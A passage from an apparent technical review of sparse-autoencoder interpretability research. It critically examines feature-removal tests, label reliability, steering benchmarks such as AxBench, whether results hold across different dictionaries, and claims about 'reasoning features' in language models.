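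Removal tests can also miss reliance when two features are always active and carry the same information. Holding the rest of the network at its normal values reveals the importance of a feature whose backup is normally silent, but it doesn't help here, because the duplicate's normal value is enough for the task. The score falls only if researchers remove both features, which shows that the model relies on the pair. Because feature splitting can spread one concept across several features, removing single features will tend to underestimate reliance.

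The information may also lie in the part of the activation that the SAE can't reconstruct, which stays in place when researchers remove a feature. In the work on Pythia-70M, this remainder was 1 to 15% of the variance, yet deleting it from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. For verb agreement, at least, the remainder was not a sufficient backup, because removing a few features destroyed the ability.

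The same remainder can make a removal look more effective than it is. Some methods delete a feature and then replace the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which also deletes everything the SAE missed. Zehavi and colleagues found that this replacement lowered performance before they had removed any features. Subtracting the feature from the original activation avoids the problem. When researchers use the reconstruction, the fair baseline is the model running on the reconstruction with every feature still in place.

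### An edit can work where a fact isn't stored

Even when a removal works, it doesn't show where the model stores the information. Hase and colleagues made a related point about editing in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). Causal tracing garbles the name in a question, restores the normal activations at one layer, and checks whether the right answer comes back. Researchers had used it to decide which layers store a fact, assuming these would be the best ones to edit. Hase and colleagues found that the tracing results gave no insight into which layer to edit to replace the fact. Edits also worked at layers where tracing gave no sign that the model stored it.

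The residual stream makes this less surprising. A later layer can override a fact that an early layer supplied, and both the successful edit and the original fact end up in the same stream. Similarly, if steering with a feature at layer 20 improves an answer, the relevant knowledge may have entered at layer 5, layer 20, or somewhere in between.

Removing features at layer 20 supports a somewhat stronger claim, that information passing through that point contributes to the answer. But the weights that produced the information remain. Farrell and colleagues and Zehavi and colleagues both acknowledge that their methods leave the original knowledge in the model. This matters a great deal to anyone trying to erase the knowledge, but little for measuring reliance, which concerns what the model uses while it does a task.

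### A five-stage procedure

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) combines several of these checks into one procedure. Researchers first write down what they expect and what would count as success. They then extract candidate features, intervene on them to test whether they affect the output, and repeat the tests on different kinds of text. Finally, they measure how well the features work in an application, such as a monitor that flags errors. Features that correlate with a concept remain candidates until they pass the intervention test.

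Munigety, an independent researcher, tried the procedure on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The model got all the test sentences right and favored the right name over the wrong one by odds of about 40 to 1, a difference of about 3.7 on a logarithmic scale. An SAE trained on 2,000 such sentences had at least one feature for each of the 16 names that was active mainly when that name was the answer.

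Removing one of these features lowered the margin by 0.67 on average for sentences with that name as the answer, which halves the odds, and hardly affected the other sentences. Removing 15 features together still left 98.4% of answers correct. Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the task but aren't necessary for it, because the network has redundant ways to do it, and suggests that this is typical of language models.

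The experiment is a weak test of redundancy. The paper's ten listed features belong to ten different names, so removing them all takes away only one listed feature for any given answer. If the names are equally common and the effects simply add up, the average margin should fall by 10 × 0.67 / 16, or about 0.42. It fell by 0.39, which is close to that estimate. Accuracy is also an insensitive measure when the starting margin is so large, because it would take about six losses of 0.67 on the same sentence to change the answer. A better test would remove every feature for one name.

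Munigety also reports that the most selective features had the smallest effects, with a correlation of −0.56 between selectivity and the drop in margin. With only ten features, unrelated quantities would produce a correlation at least this strong about 9% of the time. Zehavi and colleagues found that more selective features usually gave better results in their unlearning experiments. The two findings are compatible because a feature can have a small effect on its target and an even smaller one on everything else.

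The fourth stage, in which Munigety reworded the sentences, produced the most useful result. The features were nearly as active as before, but removing them lowered the margin by only 0.42, compared with 0.89 on the original wording. The paper elsewhere gives the figure for the original wording as 0.67, so the size of the decline is uncertain, though there is a decline either way. A feature can therefore remain a reliable sign of a concept while the model depends on it less. For benchmarks, the result of a removal test on one question format may not hold for another.

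The fifth stage is less informative. It estimates, using assumed costs, that a monitor built on these features would cut the cost of a customer-service system's errors by 99%. But the features were calibrated to detect when a particular name is the answer, and GPT-2 made no mistakes on the original task, so the calibration couldn't show whether the features would detect mistakes.

The third stage of Munigety also has a gap. Researchers can use patching, ablation or steering, and a feature counts as a finding if the intervention changes behaviour in the predicted direction. A feature that raises a benchmark score when amplified would pass, even if the model never uses it. To support a claim of reliance, the stage would have to require a removal or a rescue test at natural values.

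## Do the labels describe what the features do, and would another dictionary find the same ones?

Removing a feature can show that a model needs it, but identifying the capability it contributes depends on the feature's label. Labels usually come from the texts that activate a feature, so they may not describe what the feature causes. A second SAE trained on the same model might also produce a dictionary that divides the activations differently and leads to a different list of capabilities.

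### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure what a feature responds to separately from what it promotes. For each feature, they first list the 20 next tokens that its direction would favour most if it were the model's final output, a shortcut called the logit lens. For one feature, the list begins with five spellings of "hair".

The *input score* uses 20 to 100 sentences on which the feature is strongly active. In each sentence Arad and colleagues find the token with the highest activation. If $T$ is the collection of these tokens and $\ell$ is the feature's list,

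$$S_{in} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

A feature that peaks on a listed token in 15 of 20 sentences therefore has an input score of 0.75.

The *output score* needs an intervention. The model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience," while the researchers raise the feature by ten times the activation of whichever feature is strongest there. They then take the listed token that the model now ranks highest, with rank $r$ and probability $p$, and compute

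$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p, \qquad S_{out} = P_{steered} - P_{unsteered}$$

where $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the bracket is close to 1 for any token with a noticeable probability. An output score of 0.8 means, in effect, that amplifying the feature gave one of its listed tokens a probability of about 80%.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Most features had at least one score near zero, but a few scored well on both.

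A layer-8 feature that peaks on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". The "hair" feature, at layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Presumably it is active on the words just before "hair", so a label based on the tokens that activate it most would miss its effect on the output.

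Keeping only features with high output scores made steering more successful. The average number of listed tokens in a 20-token continuation rose from about 0.5 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Keeping random subsets of the same size changed the average little. The comparison is partly circular because the same list of tokens defines both the output score and steering success.

The output score has two drawbacks as a measure of reliance. It measures a feature's effect at a strength far above normal, so it is evidence of control rather than reliance. It also gives low scores to features that act early. A feature that helps the model interpret a question could be essential to the answer without promoting the words on its list. Choosing features by output score therefore favours those that promote particular words, and a feature that promotes the letters A to D would score very highly.

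### The dispute over AxBench

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests whether a method can bring a given concept into a model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, so steering that makes the model talk about baseball whatever the user asked scores zero.

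SAE features did poorly, as the results for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B show. The last two rows come from Arad and colleagues, who reran the SAE part of the test.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (a small trained addition to the weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained on labelled examples) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
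| Difference between average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, original test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, rerun, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, which is correct relative to the original test. Relative to their own rerun, filtering by output score multiplied the result by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose feature failed the filter, while the averages for the other methods include all concepts. So the result shows that SAE steering works well for some concepts, and that a single forward pass per feature helps find them.

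Jørgensen and Hansen also suspected the labels. They replaced the automatic descriptions from Neuronpedia that AxBench used with the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts. For each pair of a feature and a tag, they predicted that a post had the tag if the feature was active on more than a certain share of its tokens. They scored these predictions with a calibrated F1 score, which makes rare and common tags comparable. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of posts predicted to have the tag that do have it) and recall (the share of posts with the tag that were predicted to have it). They then kept the 50 best pairs, tuned the steering strength for each feature separately, and scored the steering on instructions that they hadn't used for tuning.

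With features and labels chosen this way, steering did about as well as LoRA on several of the forums, though still worse than prompting. Most of the gap between steering and prompting closed on the rating for including the concept, the only one of the three ratings that depends on the label. Steering with a random sample of 100 features and their Neuronpedia labels did about as badly as in the original test, which suggests the choice of features and labels accounted for most of the improvement.

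Their pipeline also discards features with very low output scores, but leaving out this step made the results only slightly worse. So they had picked features almost entirely by when they are active, and the features still caused what their labels described. Arad and colleagues, by contrast, found that activations are a poor guide to steering, perhaps because they looked at different features. A feature that is active throughout posts about baseball, and hardly anywhere else, is more likely to represent the concept of baseball than one that peaks on a single word.

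The rebuttal is good evidence that some labels correctly describe what their features cause the model to do. But it covers only the 50 best pairs from a dictionary of about 131,000 features, so it doesn't show that a typical label is right. The labels are also topics, and AxBench counts steering as successful if the model includes the topic in its answer. A feature labelled "arithmetic" could get the top score for making the model mention arithmetic without improving its ability to do it.

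### Does a dictionary with clearer labels steer better?

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared whole dictionaries. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe each feature from some examples, then use the description to predict which other texts would activate the feature. They measured usefulness by the AxBench score, averaged over 100 features per SAE.

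They then looked at every pair of SAEs and asked whether the more interpretable one also steered better. Ignoring ties, Kendall's coefficient is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The result was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), which means the more interpretable SAE was better for steering in about 65% of the 4,005 pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

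The association varied across sparsity levels. $\tau$ was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token, and −0.22 among those with about 520, which is within the range of chance. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs of equal sparsity, $\tau$ averaged 0.17, with an interval that includes zero. Part of the overall association may therefore arise because sparser SAEs tend to be both easier to describe and better for steering.

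A comparison between dictionaries can't settle whether the well-labelled features *within* a dictionary are the ones that steer. Wang and colleagues approach that question by selecting features with a new measure. For the $k$ most probable next tokens, they compute

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_j$$

and pick the features whose amplification changes $C_k$ the most, in either direction. The measure takes no account of the label or of which words become more likely. It nevertheless improved steering scores by 52.5% on average compared with selection by output score. They tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the best, which would raise the result somewhat in any case.

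After this selection, interpretability no longer predicted usefulness, with a coefficient of about zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is irrelevant at best for the most effective features. But in their outline of the method, they describe this last comparison as between interpretability and the *gain* from selection. If every dictionary gained about the same amount, the gain would be unrelated to interpretability, and the more interpretable dictionaries would still steer better. The first result, a weak positive association, is safer to rely on.

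### A label that holds at only some strengths

A feature's effect can match its label when steered at one strength and differ from it at another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen arrange the steering conditions in a *steering grid*, whose columns are coefficients and whose rows are the feature alone, a set of features together, and random directions that change the residual stream by the same amount. Testing a label by steering one feature at one strength fills only one cell of this grid.

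Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's main example is a feature of Qwen3-1.7B that activates most strongly on self-disclaimers, in which a chatbot points out that it is an AI. When asked about its identity, the unsteered model wrote a disclaimer 87.5% of the time. Amplifying the feature with a coefficient of 500 made the model take on the voice of a contemplative philosopher. At 1,000 the disclaimers disappeared, although the label suggests that amplification would produce more of them. The researchers conclude that the label describes a *regime*, meaning what the direction does within a certain range, and that the direction has other effects outside that range.

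A coefficient of 500 is about a third of the average length of the residual stream at that layer, and only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent. In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing a feature labelled "self-disclaimer" caused a similar switch, to a collective "we", and the text stayed coherent. One could predict from that label that suppression would remove disclaimers, but not that a collective voice would replace them. The researchers found no other coherent switch among the 50 top-ranked Qwen features, because the text had usually broken down by the strength at which its style changed. So it isn't clear how common such switches are.

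That screen depended on a better test of coherence than the usual detectors, which look for loops and very short answers. In some settings, those detectors flagged no breakdown even though the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level. Steering studies that rely on them may therefore be counting damaged text as a success.

The grid's second row bears more directly on capabilities. Three Qwen features with labels about philosophy of mind, self-disclaimers and wonder each seemed to control the same introspective style. Suppressing any one of them at −500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three at −500 turned much of this text into sentence templates full of placeholders. The combined push is nearly twice as long as a single one, but its size alone doesn't seem to explain the placeholders. At a matched size, a strict detector found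 placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers with the three features and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions.

The three labels don't suggest any effect on recipes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the features as jointly necessary for writing with concrete content. That claim is stronger than the test supports, because the test subtracts the same amount at every token, even where the features are inactive. Setting the three features to zero, or to their values in similar texts, would show whether the model uses them to write recipes.

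### The same feature in different contexts

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* does use removal, and asks whether the effect of removing a feature is the same everywhere. The method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), sets one feature to zero in up to 64 contexts where it is active. For each context $c$ it records a vector $\Delta_c$ with the change in the model's score for every possible next token. The baseline is the SAE's reconstruction with the feature still in place. The average agreement between contexts is

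$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{c \neq c'} \cos(\Delta_c, \Delta_{c'})$$

$C$ is close to 1 if removing a feature always lowers the score of "France" and of little else, and close to 0 if it lowers the score of "apple" in one context and "car" in another. When there is no single shared direction, FEGA checks for simpler structure, such as effects that all lie within a few dimensions.

The experiments compare two kinds of feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. *Value-like* features concern stored facts, here the country a city is in. *Pointer-like* features are associated with an operation on whatever the prompt contains. Their tasks include copying the word that followed an earlier pattern, giving the label that the prompt assigns to certain trigger words, and applying rules about invented categories. A translation task involves both kinds. A feature counted as pointer-like if it was active on at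 least 90% of a task's examples, across nearly all the families of prompts.

The model relies on these pointer-like features, according to a fairly demanding test. With one SAE, setting nine of them to zero reduced accuracy on the trigger-word task from 100% to 18.4%. Setting nine other features of similar frequency and strength to zero left accuracy at 93.6% on average. Both sets of features are almost always active, so zero is equally unusual for both, and general disruption can't explain most of the drop.

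Yet hardly any had a consistent effect on the output. Of the 239 features selected across three SAEs and four tasks, counting repeats, three each had effects in a single direction, three each had effects within a few dimensions, 74 had widely spread effects, and 159 fitted none of the categories. Among the 10,632 value-like features with enough data, 25 had a single direction, while about 19% showed some simpler structure. These counts depend on FEGA's thresholds, and some features may have fitted no category because there was too little data. But single directions are so rare that moderately different thresholds probably wouldn't change the main result.

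A feature that helps the model copy should have a different effect each time, because the word to copy changes, so an inconsistent effect doesn't rule out a capability. A feature that always promotes the same tokens is more likely to supply a particular word, a style or an answer format. Selecting features that have a reliable effect when steered by a fixed amount will therefore tend to miss general skills. This may partly explain why searches for features that raise multiple-choice scores find so many related to formatting.

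### Predicting side effects before steering

Inconsistent effects would matter less if researchers could tell in advance which features have them. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tried to predict this for 300 features in each of four models. Duan added one unit of each feature's direction at the last token of a set of texts, then measured *stability* and *collateral*. Stability is how closely the effect on the next-token scores agrees with the feature's average effect, ignoring its sign. Collateral is the number of features in a later layer that change noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the output.

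A simple regression then predicted both from facts available without steering, such as how crowded the feature's neighbourhood is, which other features are active alongside it, and how strongly its direction would affect the output if no later layers intervened. To test the predictions, Duan steered on new texts with features that had not been used to fit the regression, some predicted to be clean and others messy.

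| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral, clean | Collateral, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The differences were statistically significant on both measures in GPT-2, on stability alone in Pythia, and on collateral alone in Gemma and Llama. The best predictor also varied by model, so a researcher would have to fit the screen again for each one. It was crowding in GPT-2, the direct effect on the output for collateral in Pythia and Llama, and the length of the encoder's direction in Gemma. In the two larger models, even the clean features had a stability of only about 0.2. This fits FEGA's finding that consistent effects are rare, which came from removing features rather than adding them.

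Crowding is a particular problem when a feature's label is used to explain a steering effect. *Look Before You Steer* found that crowded features tend to need smaller coefficients to cause refusals, with rank correlations of −0.29 in Gemma 2 2B and −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B at layer 20. The proposed reason is that steering with a crowded feature also pushes the model along its neighbours' directions. Duan found that crowded features in GPT-2 also tend to disturb more of the later features, with a correlation of 0.47. If both patterns hold in the same model, the features that are easiest to steer with often act through their neighbours, and the chosen feature's label describes only part of what causes the effect.

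### Two dictionaries for the same activations

All of these tests take the dictionary as given. But two dictionaries can describe the same activations equally well and still support different explanations. Suppose, for example, that a model uses two directions when it answers exam questions. The first indicates that the answer should be a letter, and the second that the subject is medicine. A history question gives the activation (2, 0) and a medical one gives (2, 2).

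| | Features | Total activity on a history question | Total activity on a medical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary 1 | "exam" (1, 0) and "medicine" (0, 1) | 2 | 4 |
| Dictionary 2 | "exam" (1, 0) and "medical exam" (0.71, 0.71) | 2 | 2.83 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations exactly. The penalty in SAE training favours the second because it represents the medical question with one active feature, while the first uses two. But the second dictionary's "exam" feature doesn't fire on medical questions, even though they are exam questions too. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen call this kind of failure *feature absorption*, in which a feature doesn't fire on part of the material its label covers.

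Suppose the model stops answering with a letter when the first direction is removed. In dictionary 1, removing "exam" lowers the score on every question. In dictionary 2, removing "exam" has no effect on medical questions, but removing "medical exam" makes the model fail them. The texts that activate "medical exam" are all about medicine, so its label will probably be "medicine", and a researcher would report that the model relies on medical knowledge, even though the score fell because the model stopped answering with a letter. Adding "medical exam" on a history question would also make a letter more likely. Something like this might explain why features labelled with health or monetary amounts were among those that helped on multiple-choice tests, though nobody has checked.

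Removing *both* features gives the same result with either dictionary, because the two pairs span the same plane. Claims about a group of features that covers a region of activation space therefore depend less on the dictionary than claims about a single feature.

### What changes with the seed, the width and the design

Training an SAE starts from random numbers that depend on the seed, and different seeds lead to different features (Paulo and Belrose, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2026). Two ways of dividing up the activations can easily have almost the same loss, and the starting numbers may then decide which one the SAE learns. Jørgensen and Hansen, who defend SAEs, cite Paulo and Belrose for the point that a dictionary is not guaranteed to list every feature.

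Width has a similar effect. Leask and colleagues argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) that no set of basic features stays the same as the dictionary grows. If a wider SAE splits one feature into several, there is no more reason to treat the new features as the model's own units than the original. Duan's results also changed with width. In Llama, increasing the dictionary from about 32,000 features to 128,000 preserved most of the ability to predict side effects, but the screen went from selecting features with less collateral to selecting more stable ones.

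The removal experiments in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* show how much the choice of SAE matters for questions about reliance. The three SAEs each have about 65,000 features and read the same layer of the same model, but they differ in how training enforces sparsity. The ReLU version uses a penalty. The TopK version keeps a fixed number of active features per token, and the Matryoshka version also trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the large one. Each cell gives the number of selected features and the accuracy after removing them all. Accuracy before removal was 100%.

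| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying after a pattern | 5 features, 95.7% | 5 features, 65.1% | 4 features, 64.3% |
| Label for trigger words | 25 features, 76.5% | 9 features, 18.4% | 14 features, 19.9% |
| Invented rules | 78 features, 71.3% | 22 features, 47.1% | 20 features, 17.9% |
| Translation | 27 features, 89.9% | 14 features, 72.9% | 16 features, 66.0% |

A researcher using the ReLU dictionary would conclude that the trigger-word task depends moderately on 25 features, while one using the TopK dictionary would conclude that the same task in the same model depends mostly on nine. The selection rule may contribute to the difference, since requiring 90% activity selects different features in dictionaries with different patterns of sparsity. But any selection rule has to be applied to some dictionary, and this one used the same standard for all three.

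Whether two tasks appear to share a capability also depends on the dictionary. The reported overlap implies that 8 of the 14 trigger-word features in the Matryoshka SAE are also on the translation list, compared with at most 6 of 25 in the ReLU SAE. Someone looking for a general skill of following patterns in the prompt would find much better support for it in the Matryoshka SAE.

Some conclusions hold across dictionaries. In all 12 combinations of task and SAE, removing the selected features did more damage than removing comparable ones. No pointer-like feature appeared on the country task's list in any of the three SAEs. The broader claim that following patterns in the prompt and recalling countries depend on different parts of the activation space has more support than any claim about a particular feature.

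### Would random directions do as well?

It may not even matter whether the dictionary is trained. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs whose encoder or decoder directions stayed frozen at their random starting values. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, these did about as well as fully trained SAEs at causal editing and at sparse probing, in which a simple classifier tries to detect a concept from a few features.

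Projecting a vector onto many random directions preserves much of the information in it, which helps explain the probing result. With tens of thousands of directions to choose from, a classifier can usually find a few that correlate with a given concept, even if the dictionary contains no meaningful units. A good probing score is therefore weak evidence that the model computes with those features. The editing result is more troubling, because editing is supposed to test causation.

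SAE features have also had larger effects than random directions elsewhere, including in the experiment with the three Qwen features and in Seo and Kim's work on unlearning. These comparisons show that the chosen features had some specific effect, but not that they are the model's own units, because features from any dictionary would also have larger effects than random directions if they pointed roughly the right way.

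Random directions aren't a neutral baseline. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's runs, random pushes of matched size reduced the variety of words in the model's output by a third. A feature that beats random directions may therefore do something useful, or it may only do less harm. Random features from the same dictionary, matched for how often and how strongly they are active, are a stricter control for testing whether the chosen features matter. But they don't show whether the dictionary is better than a random one, so an experiment needs both controls to answer both questions.

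### Reading a list of capabilities

SAE features can be useful without being unique. Removing gender features improved Marks and colleagues' profession classifier, and that improvement would still be real if an SAE trained with another seed had split gender into different features. Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour needs a set of features that works, and can test this directly.

A list of capabilities is a stronger claim because it specifies how many abilities there are, where one ends and the next begins, and which ones the model uses for a task. All three changed between dictionaries in the examples above. With a single SAE, a researcher can't tell whether "structured data" and "health" are two things the model uses or two parts of one format signal.

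Training a second SAE with another seed, and a third with another width, would help show whether the selected features reflect something the model relies on. Researchers could run the same selection in each SAE, then remove whole groups of features and compare the effects on the task and on closely related tasks. If removing the features with medical labels lowers scores on medical questions but not on history questions in every dictionary, when the model can answer only with a letter, that would be good evidence that the model relies on something specific to medicine. If the effect appears in only one dictionary, the entry on the list probably reflects how that SAE divides up the activations. If the effect disappears when the model can answer only with a letter, the entry probably reflects the format of the test.

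## Do "reasoning features" show that a model is reasoning?

Researchers have used feature labels to infer that models reason, but a "reasoning" label is harder to check than one such as "baseball". Anyone can compare the "baseball" label with the texts that activate the feature, but reasoning has no fixed subject or vocabulary. Much of the evidence comes from reasoning models, which are trained to write a long *trace* of intermediate steps before the answer. These traces contain many words like "wait" and "alternatively". A feature that is active around such words may help check a step, or it may only respond to the way people write when they check one.

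### Scoring features by reasoning words

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) based their method on these words. They looked for words that appear much more often in the traces of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, than in ordinary written solutions to the same problems. After dropping words that are common in books, they chose ten. They then trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller model trained on R1's traces.

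Let $D_R$ be all tokens close to a reasoning word, from two before it to three after it, and $D_{\neg R}$ all other tokens. With $\mu(i, D)$ for the average activation of feature $i$ on a set of tokens,

$$\mathrm{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu(i, D_R)}{\sum_j \mu(j, D_R)}\,H_i^{0.7} - \frac{\mu(i, D_{\neg R})}{\sum_j \mu(j, D_{\neg R})}$$

Each fraction is the feature's share of all feature activity on those tokens. $H_i$ is an entropy that runs from 0, if the feature is active near only one of the ten words, to 1, if it is equally active near all of them.

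Suppose a feature accounts for 0.4% of the activity near reasoning words and 0.1% elsewhere. If it is equally active near all ten words, its score is 0.3%. If it is active near only two of them, $H_i$ is 0.30 and the score drops to about 0.07%. If it is active near only one, the score is −0.1%. The formula therefore filters out a feature that responds only to "wait", but not one that responds to hesitant language in general.

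Galichin and colleagues manually checked the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to track uncertainty, exploration of alternatives or reflection on earlier steps. They then steered with one feature at a time, adding its direction at twice its highest recorded activation. In one example, the model had to convert a point to polar coordinates. Steering lengthened its trace from about 1,500 to 2,000 tokens, and the steered trace ended with a review of what the model had checked. The model gave the right answer both with and without steering.

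The table shows the percentage of correct answers, taking the most common answer from four attempts, and the average trace length in thousands of tokens. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition, MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Feature steered | AIME 2024 | Length | MATH-500 | Length | GPQA Diamond | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
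| None | 53.3 | 12.4 | 93.2 | 3.9 | 50.0 | 7.9 |
| 4395 | 56.7 | 14.7 | 95.4 | 4.1 | 52.0 | 8.5 |
| 16778 | 56.7 | 14.1 | 94.0 | 4.7 | 51.0 | 9.0 |
| 61104 | 66.7 | 12.0 | 95.0 | 3.6 | 53.0 | 7.5 |
| 3942 | 56.7 | 11.1 | 93.0 | 3.4 | 46.5 | 6.7 |

The 13-point gain on AIME from steering feature 61104 is only four more correct answers, because the test has 30 problems. Even if steering made no correct answers wrong, four changes would all go in the same direction by chance about one time in eight, and this feature was the best of ten. The MATH-500 gains have a selection problem because Galichin and colleagues used the same benchmark twice. They first tried all 46 features on it, found nine that improved the score by at least half a point, and then reported results for features from that group.

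GPQA was not used to select the features, and steering with six features raised the model's score on it by between 1 and 4 points. This is better evidence that steering can help. But all six gains are measured against the same unsteered score, so if that score was low by chance, every feature would look useful.

Longer traces are also only loosely related to better answers. Feature 61104 had the largest gain on AIME but shortened the traces on all three benchmarks. The paper's abstract pairs a gain of 2.2 points with traces that are 20.5% longer, but these figures come from different features. On MATH-500, feature 4395 gained 2.2 points with traces about 5% longer, while feature 16778 gained 0.8 points with traces 20.5% longer. If amplifying a feature makes the model write more checks, its label may correctly describe the style of the trace, but the checks may not be what improves the answer.

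### Features that appear with reasoning training

Galichin and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on benchmark scores. They trained an SAE on ordinary text with Llama 3.1 8B, the model that the distilled version was made from, and looked for the 46 features in the SAE's dictionary. They counted a feature as present if some direction in the dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it, and found none of the 46. They then continued training the SAE with the reasoning model, with reasoning traces, or with both.

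| Model | Text | Share of the 46 features present |
|---|---|---|
| Base | ordinary | 0% |
| Base | reasoning traces | 4% |
| Reasoning | ordinary | 0% |
| Reasoning | reasoning traces | 51% or 60%, depending on the order of training |

This is fairly good evidence against the simplest sceptical account, in which the features just detect English words. The features hardly appear when the base model processes the same traces, so they seem to reflect something learned in reasoning training.

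It is still unclear what the model learned. The same training taught it to write "wait" at certain moments, so a feature that only prepares the model to write "wait" would appear at the same stage. A more direct test would start from traces in which the model makes a mistake, writes "wait" and corrects itself. Researchers could remove the feature at that point but leave the word in the text. If corrections became rarer, the feature would be helping the model check its work in some way beyond producing the word. If the model corrected itself just as often, either the word would be enough to prompt the correction or another part of the model would be responsible for it.

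### Solutions in words and in symbols

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, tried to avoid features for style by comparing two kinds of solution. For each of 100 mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 described the method in words and then wrote it out in symbols. A feature's score is the average difference between its activity on the two versions,

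$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} \left|\alpha_t^{x_p} - \alpha_t^{y_p}\right|$$

where $x_p$ is the verbal solution to problem $p$ and $y_p$ the symbolic one. Features for commas and sentence breaks are about equally active on both, so they cancel out.

This formula might also cancel out a feature for reasoning itself. A feature that tracked the deduction rather than its presentation should be about as active in words as in symbols, so the formula would rank it near the bottom. The top-ranked features distinguish prose from notation, including one that Li and colleagues describe as responding to numeric expressions.

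Steering with features from this ranking raised the distilled DeepSeek model's scores by between 1.7 points on harder MATH problems and 4.8 points on MathOAI, the set that had supplied the 100 problems. On two models without reasoning training, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 2.7. Li and colleagues measured the GSM8K results on 300 questions that they also used to look for good features and settings, and a three-point gain on that set is nine more correct answers.

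They then derived a steering direction without an SAE, using the direction along which the verbal and symbolic solutions differ most overall. On the DeepSeek model, this scored the same as the SAE features on GSM8K, better on two other benchmarks and 0.4 points worse on MathOAI. So the improvement doesn't depend on finding those particular features, which weakens any explanation that names one of them as the source of the reasoning.

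They also report longer answers after steering, but measured this on the quarter of questions with the shortest original answers. If answer lengths vary from run to run, these questions will tend to get longer answers the next time, even without steering. Comparing two unsteered runs would show how much of the increase comes from the selection.

### A feature that works like the word "Since"

Many steering studies don't compare steering with a simple change to the prompt. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) makes this comparison on school mathematics problems, using Gemma 2 base models, which haven't had chat training. To find candidate features, Xie compared the most active features at the end of a plain question with those at the end of the same question after eight worked examples, and kept the ones that appeared only with the examples.

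A large constant coefficient made the 2B model write "Since Since Since". Xie therefore let the coefficient shrink as the answer went on:

$$\alpha_t = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{1+\omega t}\right)^{k}$$

Here $t$ counts the generated tokens, and $\omega$ and $k$ control how fast the steering fades. With $\alpha = 400$, $\omega = 0.5$ and $k = 3$, the coefficient is 400 at the first token, 50 at the third and about 3 at the ninth. The steering therefore acts almost entirely on the beginning of the answer.

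The table compares Gemma 2 2B's scores when it is steered with feature 15153 and when "Since" is added to the end of the prompt instead. The scores are percentages on four sets of word problems.

| Intervention | GSM8K | ASDiv | MAWPS | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 49.1 | 56.3 | 39.6 |
| The word "Since" | 16.4 | 53.0 | 66.8 | 42.7 |
| Feature 15153 | 16.8 | 52.8 | 67.0 | 42.2 |
| Eight worked examples | 27.2 | 60.9 | 79.6 | 48.3 |

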